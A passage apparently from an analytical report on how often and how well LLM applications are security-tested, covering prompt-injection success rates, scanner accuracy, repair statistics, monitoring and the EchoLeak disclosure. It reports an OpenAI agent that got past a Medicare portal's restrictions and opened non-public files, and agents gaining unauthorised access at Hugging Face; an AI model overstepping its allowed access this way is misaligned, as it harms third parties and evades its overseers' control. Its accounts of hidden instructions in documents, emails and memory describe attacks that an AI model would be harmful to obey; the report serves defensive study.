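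Penetration tests also take time. Among teams that deploy several times a day, 84% said the findings were often or always outdated when they arrived, compared with 26% of teams that deploy monthly or less. The average test took 2.6 weeks and cost about €25,000. A company that released weekly and ordered a test for every release would spend €1.3 million a year, and two more releases would go out before each report arrived.

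The survey measures the opinions of managers across software generally, so it doesn't show how many findings on LLM applications are out of date. An old report can also describe a flaw that still exists. The survey report is inconsistent in places, giving both 51% and 64% as the share of managers who say that testing delays releases or forces them to accept known risks.

The answers also favor scheduled testing more than Aikido's argument suggests. When asked how often they would ideally test, 70% of respondents chose a fixed interval, most often quarterly, while 26% chose every release and 1% chose major changes only. Help Net Security's *Security testing was built for a slower world* adds that security leaders are more likely to support frequent testing, while engineering leaders prioritize release speed.

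### What a release check misses

A change can prompt a test only if the company knows about it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to look for unannounced changes in hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent short requests to 189 model services from 10 providers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

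Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study doesn't show whether any of the changes affected security. A provider might, for example, store an open-weight model's numbers less precisely to save money, while a company that rents the model might assume it always gets the same one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists this among several kinds of modification.

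*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies block a supplier's update until it passes their own tests. This works when the supplier lets them choose the update date. If the supplier replaces the model behind the same address, the company can only discover the change afterwards. *AI Assurance* describes an example in which a travel assistant starts to ignore one of its instructions after a quiet update. No error appears, and weeks pass before anyone notices the pattern. The guide therefore recommends running the stored tests continuously.

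The shop could run a scheduled assessment every night, trying each of its 39 attacks once, for about $1,400 a year. Fifteen nights after a silent change, it would have 585 attempts, enough to detect a rise in the attacks' success rate from 2% to 5%. A larger rise would show sooner.

Stored attacks also become less informative once a supplier has trained its model to resist them. Shi and colleagues write that relying on the fall from 92% to 18% would have led them to overestimate the security of Gemini 2.5. OpenAI reports that its then-latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. A company that never updates its list of attacks may see its scores improve while new attacks work as well as before.

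Attackers can also improve while the application stays the same. In OpenAI's repeat of an earlier red-teaming contest, human testers found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, and GPT-Red found them in 84%. If a team passed a human test on GPT-5.1 and then changed nothing, a purely change-triggered policy would not have prompted another test, even as stronger attacks became available. Once releases stop, that policy also provides no further opportunity to find flaws that earlier tests missed, whereas scheduled testing does.

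Release checks can still make scheduled tests less frequent. Suppose three of the shop's four yearly flaws come from its own changes, and the release checks catch all three. The scheduled tests then have only one flaw a year left to find, and the best interval between them rises from six months to a year. Excluding the cost of the release checks, the combined cost of scheduled tests and open flaws falls from $120,000 to $60,000. If the checks catch only half of those three flaws, the best interval is about seven and a half months and the combined cost is about $95,000.

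## Whether assessments find weaknesses and get them fixed

Testing an application protects it only if the testers find a weakness and someone then repairs it. If tests find half of the flaws and the developers fix 38% of those, each round removes 19% of the flaws and leaves 81% open to attackers. Both shares are hard to measure. Testers can miss a flaw because a language model's output varies, and most of the figures on repair come from one company that sells tests.

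### Attacks that work only some of the time

Suppose a hidden instruction in a help article gets the shop's chatbot to reveal private data in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A tester who stops there therefore has a 36% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

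| How often the attack works | At least one success in 3 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 2% | 6% | 64% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 63% |

Some tests try each attack only a few times. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) tested language models with Garak, an open-source scanner that sends prepared attacks to a model and scores the replies. It ran each attack three times per model, which would miss an attack with a 2% success rate 94% of the time. When the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, repeated its attempts to hijack AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

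Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Very strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

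A likely reason is that some attacks work often and others hardly ever. In an extreme case, four attacks out of 100 work half the time and the other 96 never work. The average success rate is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each attack will reveal only those four. If all 100 attacks worked 2% of the time, 50 attempts at each would reveal about 64 of them. A tester who doesn't know which case applies needs a varied list of attacks as well as many attempts at each.

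### What a clean report shows

If an attack fails 50 times in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that it works less than about 6% of the time, so it could still work 2% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row. At 10 cents per attempt, the invented price used for the shop's release check, testing that one attack would cost about $5,800.

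An assessment's result covers only the attacks the tester tried, in the setting where they were tried. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. A clean result for a supplier's model in one product is therefore weak evidence about the same model's security in another. Attackers can also adapt. NIST reports that a model that resisted previously tested attacks did far worse against new ones written specifically for it.

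For ordinary code, such as the order tool's ownership check, a single clean result is much stronger evidence.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testers can sometimes estimate the risk from attacks that have failed every time so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that each query has its own probability of producing an unwanted output. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one unwanted output from n queries is

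1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few dangerous queries can account for most of this risk, and a small test may include none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore measure how the highest probabilities grow as they add queries, and extrapolate the trend. They find that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a roughly constant factor.

Suppose the worst query in 100 causes a failure one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 causes one one time in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a quarter. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 10,000 will cause a failure with probability 10⁻²·²⁵, and the worst in 100,000 with probability of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, but by the time the application had handled 100,000,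 it would have faced a query that causes a failure about one time in 50.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too rough to certify an application as safe. The method also assumes that later queries will resemble the ones tested, but an attacker may try different ones. Most of the experiments used the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, which a company renting a model may not be able to see.

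A forecast also doesn't give staff an example of the failure to study so they can fix it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of finding rare unwanted behaviour with fewer queries. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline. The baseline samples the model until it has real examples of the behaviour and then trains on them, so someone still has to wait for the rare failure to happen.

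### Evidence from Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 products that use generative AI. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests of the model alone miss attacks on the application around it. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language rare in the model's training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then used a hidden instruction to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Each step depended on the one before, so running a list of separate prompts would not have uncovered the whole attack.

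Another product processed videos with an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media tool. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the service send requests to internal systems. This well-known kind of flaw is unrelated to how the model responds to prompts. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one image-reading model, instructions written on a picture got past safeguards that usually stopped the same request in text. The team uses its own software, PyRIT, to try more attacks and estimate how often each works, but still relies on people to choose targets and judge replies in specialised fields such as medicine.

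These cases show that skilled testers can find serious flaws in LLM applications, but not how many flaws the testers missed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) describes presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk as verging on "security theater". The danger for the shop is that managers will treat a clean report from a tester who only sent prompts as proof that the whole application is safe.

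### How much one tester finds

Having several people test the same system gives a rough measure of how much each one misses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours each testing a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities. Each person found between 3 and 13, or about seven on average, which is 14% of the total. The average tester probably found an even smaller share of the network's actual vulnerabilities, since all ten may have missed some of the same ones.

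Most testers found the same two vulnerabilities, but most of the others were each found by only one or two testers. Every tester found at least one critical flaw, so a single test was useful. But because different testers found different flaws, a company could pay for a second test, receive a completely different list of flaws, and wrongly conclude that they had all appeared since the first test.

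An LLM application is much smaller than this network, so a tester could cover more of it in the same time, which makes the 14% figure a poor estimate for a chatbot. The figure still supports changing testers between assessments.

Software may make additional tests affordable. Lin and colleagues also built ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating AI agents. Its better version found nine valid vulnerabilities and finished second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS submitted more false reports than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces. It used models available in 2025, so these results probably understate what newer models can do.

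### Errors in scanners' scores

A scanner can make thousands of attempts, but it must also judge whether each one succeeded. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared Garak with Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval. Garak had the largest range of attacks, mostly from fixed lists. Giskard could tailor attacks to a description of the application, PyRIT could hold a whole conversation, and CyberSecEval concentrated on insecure code. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that, in the worst case, Garak misjudged the outcome of 37% of attacks.

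A newer study from the same company, Fujitsu, suggests that the problem persists. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 categories of Garak's attacks against three models. They scored each reply twice, once with Garak's own judges, which are mostly rules that look for certain words or patterns, and once with a language model, Grok 4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six.

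For those 22 categories, Erez and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.2, to provide reference answers. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok agreed 89% of the time, with large differences between categories:

| Attack | Garak's judges | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2% | 94% |
| Asking for malicious software | 21% | 95% |
| Hiding instructions in other text | 89% | 91% |
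| Getting the model to repeat its training data | 88% | 79% |

The reference answers can also be wrong. They matched the first author's judgements in 93% of a sample of 200, so the percentages in the table are approximate. Erez and colleagues recommend replacing only the judges that perform badly. Doing so raised accuracy to nearly 89% and added $1.66 to the cost of a scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing all of them.

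A judge's errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 attempts and 20 succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones, so the shop will record a success rate of 6.7% instead of 2%. Staff who review the flagged conversations will find that most are harmless, and they will not see two of the real successes.

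### Cobalt's figures on repair

The largest body of data on repairs comes from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, along with a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. Cobalt anonymised its customers' data and gave it to Cyentia, a research firm, to analyse.

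Testers rated 32% of the findings from AI and LLM tests as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Organisations had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of test. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) put the previous year's figure at 21%. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a resolution rate of 77% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

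The 32% is a share of the findings, so it doesn't show that LLM applications have a greater number of serious flaws than other software. At these rates, an LLM test with ten findings and a website test with 27 would each include about three high-risk ones. Cobalt also counts ordinary web flaws, such as SQL injection, in AI products, so some findings don't concern the model.

The 38% may understate the share of flaws that organisations eventually fix. LLM applications are new, so organisations have probably had less time to fix flaws in them than in older kinds of software. The rise from 21% also shows that a low rate can change quickly.

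Cyentia reports that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, while organisations together have resolved 52% of all findings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes minor flaws, which a company may reasonably leave alone, and gives more weight to organisations with many findings.

### Why repairs appear to take longer

The median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in the 2025 data to 36 days in 2026. Cobalt explains that teams used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on harder ones, which may require a redesign or help from a supplier.

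The median repair time can rise even when a team fixes more flaws, because it includes only the flaws that have been fixed. Suppose a team has ten findings in the first year and fixes two of them, in 10 and 28 days, for a median of 19. The next year it has ten similar findings and fixes four, in 10, 28, 44 and 90 days. The median rises to 36 days, although the team fixed the easy flaws just as quickly and twice as many flaws in total. But a median could also rise because teams have become slower. Comparing repair times for the same kind of flaw in both years would show which explanation is right.

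Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends measuring half-life, which is roughly the time a team takes to fix half of its findings. The measure takes open findings into account as well as fixed ones. For high-risk findings of all kinds, the half-life was 10 days for the best organisations and 249 days for the slowest tenth. Taken at face value, a resolution rate of 38% means that the high-risk AI findings haven't yet reached their half-life.

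Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) reports that the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings of all kinds, so the 36 days for AI findings is not unusually long. AI findings seem to differ mainly in how many of them organisations fix at all.

### Whether frequent testing speeds up repair

Cyentia reports that teams with a "programmatic" approach to testing are 4.5 times as likely as other teams to resolve critical findings within three days. Cobalt describes this approach as continuous, integrated into software development and guided by risk. The other teams test mainly to comply with rules, or only when needed. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* that Cobalt used the result to argue that frequent testing is linked to faster repair.

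Frequent testing plausibly helps teams fix more of their findings. A team that tests every month gets a few findings at a time, while the developers still remember the code, whereas one that tests once a year may receive 40 at once and put most of them aside.

However, good staffing could produce the same figure even if testing had no effect. Suppose half of all teams are well staffed and fix 45% of critical findings within three days, while the rest fix 5%, regardless of how often they test. If 90% of the well-staffed teams and 10% of the others are programmatic, programmatic teams will fix 41% within three days and non-programmatic teams will fix 9%, a ratio of about 4.6. Yet testing more often would not help an understaffed team fix findings faster. Causation could also run the other way, since a team that already fixes flaws quickly has more reason to pay for frequent tests.

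The survey also found that 57% of top executives believe their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, but only 15% of practitioners agree. If the figure of 4.5 is based on what respondents said about their own teams, it may partly depend on who answered.

Cobalt has also presented the number in different ways. A Cobalt (2026) marketing page describes organisations that fix critical AI findings "4.5x faster", and a Cobalt director told Help Net Security that organisations focusing on verified flaws are 4.5 times as likely to meet their deadlines. Being 4.5 times as likely to finish within three days doesn't mean finishing 4.5 times faster, and Cyentia's published finding isn't limited to AI.

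All the organisations in the data had paid for a test. Companies that never test may repair flaws less well, or may have simpler applications with less to repair. Customers also choose which applications to have tested, and may choose the ones that worry them most. Cobalt sells testing, so it gains if readers conclude that LLM applications are dangerous and need frequent testing. These problems don't make the counts false, and a low repair rate doesn't make a testing company look good. But a difference between customers who chose to test in different ways is not enough to justify frequent testing.

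### Why repairs stall

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low repair rate largely to flaws in the language models themselves, which customers often can't fix. He recommends continuous testing and blocking the models' access to data. Blocking access is the more useful recommendation, because testing more often would not help a company repair a model it can't change.

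Cobalt's breakdown by type of flaw suggests that the models are only part of the explanation. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of AI findings and had a severity figure of 34.4%. If that figure is the share rated high risk, prompt injection accounted for about 40% of all high-risk AI findings. Since 62% of the high-risk findings were still open, at least a third of the open ones must have been other flaws, even if every high-risk prompt injection was still open. Some of those other flaws may also come from the model, but a company can usually fix faulty web code or excessive permissions itself.

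Other obstacles are inside the company. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) cites a shortage of staff who understand both security and AI, and immature security processes in new projects. At the shop, a security specialist might recognise that the chatbot can access too many orders but not know which instructions or tools depend on that access. The developers who do know may have moved to another project.

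Some repairs also require a redesign. Suppose the chatbot uses one database account for every customer. Adding an ownership check to the order tool takes an afternoon, but restricting each session to its own customer's records could mean changing every tool. A manager may accept the quick repair and postpone the larger one, leaving part of the tester's report unresolved.

Testers can make this worse by sending developers long lists of findings without showing which ones an attacker could use. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt told Help Net Security that engineers often face a backlog of alerts that may not be exploitable. A report that includes a working attack, the number of attempts it took and the data it exposed gives developers a better reason to fix the weakness.

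### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

A company that can't repair the model can often limit the damage. The shop could remove the chatbot's permission to alter records and require customers to confirm each refund outside the chat. Then even an attacker who got past the model in all of 1,000 attempts couldn't use it to alter a record. If the shop instead added a filter that cut an attack's success rate from 2% to 0.2%, the attacker would still have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

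Code around the model can also control how data moves. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two of Microsoft's methods. Spotlighting marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what the application may do with it. For example, the shop's code could refuse to look up an order or send an email once a customer review had entered the conversation. This rule doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it may block some legitimate requests.

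These repairs make the resolution rate harder to measure. If the shop removes a dangerous permission, the injection that exposed it may still work on the model but no longer do any harm, and testers might disagree about whether to close the finding. The shop should ask the tester to repeat the whole attack and record whether it still reaches the data or the action that made the finding serious.

Suppliers fix some model flaws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for an indirect prompt injection benchmark. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

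An upgrade or a change of supplier can therefore achieve what the application's developers can't. But this comparison comes from Anthropic, whose model did best. The shop would also need figures for repeated attacks, which suppliers don't always publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Llama, and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts.

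### A measurement that would settle the question

A randomised trial could show whether testing leads to fewer exploitable weaknesses. Researchers would recruit organisations that run LLM applications and randomly assign them to test yearly, quarterly, after changes, or only after an incident or a report. Random assignment would spread well-staffed teams evenly across the groups, which isn't possible in Cobalt's comparison.

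The researchers would measure detection by planting known flaws in a copy of each application before its assessment and counting how many the testers found. The planted flaws should include prompt injections that work only 2% of the time, faulty permissions and ordinary coding errors. The researchers would measure repair by repeating every reported attack after 30, 90 and 180 days, with enough attempts to detect one that still worked but only rarely. The trial would need about 265 findings in each group to distinguish a resolution rate of 38% from one of 50%, with the same error limits as the shop's release check. It would need more if organisations tended to fix either most of their findings or very few.

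After two years, independent testers who did not know the assignments would attack every application, count the weaknesses they could still exploit, and compare them with the earlier reports. A weakness listed in an earlier report would count as a failure of repair, and one that was present during an earlier test but missing from every report would count as a failure of detection.

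## Whether failures come to light without an assessment

A company that waits for attacks before it assesses its application can react only to the attacks it notices, and attacks on LLM applications often leave few signs. The economic models assume that the company notices every attack. In Cobalt's survey, one in five organisations reported an LLM security incident in the past year, but respondents could report only the incidents they knew about.

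### Why misuse can go unseen

In the shop's logs, the theft of 20 May looks like any other question about an order. The customer whose address leaked never saw the conversation, so she had no reason to complain.

When an attack comes through a document, the user has done nothing wrong. Suppose someone hides instructions in a help article, and the chatbot fetches it to answer a customer's question about refunds. A log of only messages and replies will contain a normal question and perhaps a slightly odd answer. Once the attacker has removed the hidden text from the article, staff may be unable to work out what happened. If the instructions made the chatbot email data to an outsider, the log won't contain the email either, because it leaves out tool calls.

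The harm can also come weeks after the attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant with long-term memory. An attacker plants a false record in the memory, and a clinician who later asks for a dosage gets a dangerous answer. The clinician's conversation contains no attack, so to find it staff would have to trace the answer back to the memory entry and then to whoever wrote it.

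### The argument for monitoring the whole application

Zhang and colleagues argue that companies should treat security failures as a normal part of running LLM applications and build ways to detect those failures. They start from the engineering rule that no software of any size is free of defects. Engineers can prove that some conventional code behaves correctly, but Zhang and colleagues hold that a language model's output varies too much for comparable proofs. Some attacks will therefore succeed however well a company prepares. Faults in conventional software usually produce recognisable symptoms, while a model's failures often depend on context and produce none. The company therefore needs records from each stage at which text enters or leaves the model.

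They describe 14 kinds of threat and match each with records that could expose it. Several would be useful to the shop:

| What to record | What staff could find with it |
|---|---|
| Requests that the chatbot refused | Someone rewording the same forbidden request until it works |
| The identity, source and a digital fingerprint of each retrieved document | An article that someone altered shortly before the trouble began |
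| Which user received which document, and whether they had permission | Private documents that reached the wrong person |
| Each tool call and the values sent to it | A refund far larger than usual |
| Each change to stored memory, and who made it | The origin of a false "fact" |
| The versions of the model, prompt and tools | A change in behaviour that began with a supplier's update |

These records would help the shop most after the researcher's letter of 10 June. Staff could use them to list every lookup since 1 March in which the person asking did not own the order, and warn the customers affected. Without the records, staff could repair the tool but would not know whose addresses had leaked.

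The shop could also set an alarm for such lookups, and it would have gone off on 20 May. But anyone who thought of that alarm would probably also have thought of the ownership check, which prevents the theft. Monitoring is more useful against weaknesses that nobody foresaw, but alarms for those have to be less specific.

Suppose the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, two of them attacks. An alarm that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations will produce about 22 alerts a day, about two of them real. If each alert takes five minutes to read, staff will need nearly two hours a day. A company with a hundred times the traffic would need about 180 hours of reading a day.

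Decoys produce fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting invented strings in one customer's data and checking whether they appear in replies to other customers. The shop could also add a few invented customers to its database. Nobody has a legitimate reason to ask about their orders, so almost every such request would deserve attention. A thief trying order numbers in sequence would soon hit a decoy, but someone who already had a particular victim's order number would not.

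To limit delay and cost, Zhang and colleagues propose checking everything with simple fixed rules and using a language model only for risky or ambiguous cases. The evidence for the second step is thin. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review not yet peer reviewed, rates the support for LLM-based intrusion detection as weak. One vendor reported that 80% of its system's alerts were correct over 120 days of use. In another test, a model sorting alerts missed at least 40% of the real attacks in one scenario. Text an attacker had placed in a log also misled a model that read it, so the monitor itself can be vulnerable to prompt injection.

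Detailed logs are also a risk. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly, but its logging system stores the customer's full card details where any administrator can read them. The shop would need to mask such details before storing them and restrict who can open the logs.

Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring in a position paper, without testing it. They did not measure how many attacks their records would expose or how often the alarms would be false. They acknowledge that a company renting a closed model can't see what happens inside it.

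Zhang and colleagues object that red teaming is intermittent and covers only the attacks that testers imagined in advance. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because its rules describe suspicious patterns that somebody has already thought of. They accept that companies must keep extending those patterns, and compare this work to continuous red teaming.

### What the public record contains

Some weaknesses come to light through published security advisories. *Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, examines advisories that developers of open-source LLM software had posted on GitHub up to June 2025. It covers 89 hand-selected applications that could not work without a language model and had more than 1,000 GitHub stars, plus three widely used inference frameworks, the programs that run a model on a company's own machines. Together these had 50 advisories, 21 for the applications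 and 29 for the frameworks.

The applications mostly had the ordinary flaws of web software. Six advisories concerned server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Five concerned stored cross-site scripting, in which hostile code saved on a page runs in other visitors' browsers. Two concerned missing ownership checks like the one in the shop's order tool. In the frameworks, the most common problems were crashes or overloads that attackers could cause (ten) and flaws that let attackers run their own code (seven).

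Gomez-Rangel and colleagues classed only three of the application flaws as specific to LLMs. They did so because the flaws exposed chats or model credentials, but all three came from conventional mistakes such as missing access checks. The low count isn't evidence that prompt injection is rare, because a GitHub advisory normally describes a flaw in published code that a new release can fix. If an attacker uses a prompt to make one company's chatbot reveal data, there may be no published code to fix and no reason to post an advisory.

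The advisory record is incomplete in other ways too. The 21 application advisories came from only ten of the 89 applications. The other 79 may have had no serious flaws, or nobody may have looked for flaws, reported them or published the reports. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues left out closed commercial products and note that developers may fix flaws quietly. An advisory also doesn't show whether anyone exploited the flaw.

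They estimated how long flaws had been open, from the release of the affected version to the release of the repaired one. The median was 41 days for applications and about 400 days for frameworks, and the averages were 234 and 504 days. Where an advisory gave no starting version, they assumed that the flaw dated from the project's first release, which probably makes some of these times too long. Four flaws had no repair, which biases the figures downward. Even so, many flaws in popular, publicly readable code stayed open for months, and fewer outsiders can inspect the shop's private code.

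### EchoLeak, January to June 2025

In the best-documented case involving a major commercial product, researchers found the weakness before any known attack. The product was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email and work documents. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the security start-up Aim Security spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. In January 2025, Aim Security's researchers found that an email could make Copilot disclose private data without the user clicking on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft.

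Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, but further problems emerged in May. Aim waited for the repair to be completed before publishing its findings on 11 June, about five months after it reported the flaw. The Decoder gives the same sequence. Aim's technology chief, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was at the very high end for such a repair. It took that long partly because the flaw was new, and Microsoft's relevant teams had to be brought in and have it explained to them.

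Microsoft said that no customers were affected. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in an assessment dated 14 June, which is included in GCVE's public entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). This is good evidence that nobody was known to have used the flaw, but weaker evidence that nobody had, because Gruss said the attack concealed its source from the user. Microsoft could have looked for traces in its own records, but neither its published statement nor the CISA entry describes what the company checked.

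EchoLeak came to light because Aim, an outside team, spent three months assessing Microsoft's product without waiting for an incident. Microsoft acted on Aim's report and apparently suffered no attack, but this is weak support for an incident-driven policy because the report came from an assessment. The shop can expect similar outside scrutiny of the components it shares with thousands of other companies, but is unlikely to get it for its own order tool.

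### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The second timeline concerns an AI agent's own conduct. No outsider attacked or misused the agent, so the case is relevant only to how long unauthorised access can go unnoticed.

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent got past restrictions on a government website for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI and the Australian government both said they had found no evidence that patients' records were accessed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what happened next.

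| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 18 June | – |
| OpenAI discovers the access | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 30 |
| Services Australia reads the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the access and another 30 to report it. It emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unread for about a day and a half until the next daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

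OpenAI already had the records it needed to find the Medicare access, which it discovered in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reports. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* says that OpenAI began the wider review partly because of a separate incident in July, when its agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The July incident thus helped uncover another that was already weeks old. This supports searching widely after any incident instead of repairing only the reported fault. If the July incident had not come to light, the Medicare access might have stayed hidden for longer.

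### Whether faster discovery leaves time to react

Language models now help people find flaws in software, which could shorten the time a company has to respond. Lbath and colleagues compared published demonstrations with ten years of public records on vulnerabilities in ordinary software. They conclude that AI agents, including those built on models anyone can download, can find vulnerabilities and prove they are real without human help.

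Vulnerability disclosures have risen sharply. The CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gained 89,749 records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Few records identify the tool used to find the vulnerability, so Lbath and colleagues can't say how much of the increase is due to language models.

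Attacks have not clearly sped up. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among those it added within 90 days of their publication, the median delay between publication and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Public attack code did not appear sooner either. Its median delay was five days in 2026, compared with one to two days in earlier years. However, the security company Mandiant found that the average time from a patch's release to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. By 2025, Mandiant estimated that the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch. Much of this decline happened before language models were finding flaws in real software.

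Demonstrations suggest that attackers could move faster. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, wrote working attacks on browsers within hours of seeing the published fixes. The records don't yet show attackers moving faster. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be absorbing the additional findings at their usual pace, or that attackers may not yet be using such systems widely or in ways the catalogues capture.

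A delay of two to five days leaves little time, and CISA listed between 24% and 30% of the exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of publication, when companies had no public warning to react to. A yearly test would come far too late for a published flaw in a component such as an inference framework, and so would waiting for an attack on the company. The company needs to follow advisories for the components it uses and be able to install patches within days. This is a form of incident-driven assessment, and it works because other people have found and published the flaw.

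Nobody publishes warnings about flaws in the shop's own code and prompts. The case for waiting depends partly on attackers never finding some of those flaws, and cheap automated searching makes that less likely for small targets as well as famous ones. The CVE figures can't be used to test this because they cover published software, not prompt injection against particular companies' chatbots.

Outside reporters may become more useful for the same reason. The records list 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Daniel Stenberg ended cURL's bounty programme because of worthless reports, but by October he was describing a high volume of good ones. However, maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports from programmes that reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected their reports more carefully.

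Lbath and colleagues therefore advise companies to search their own code with LLM-based tools, where the people who find a flaw can also repair it. They grade the evidence for this and several other defences:

| Recommendation | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
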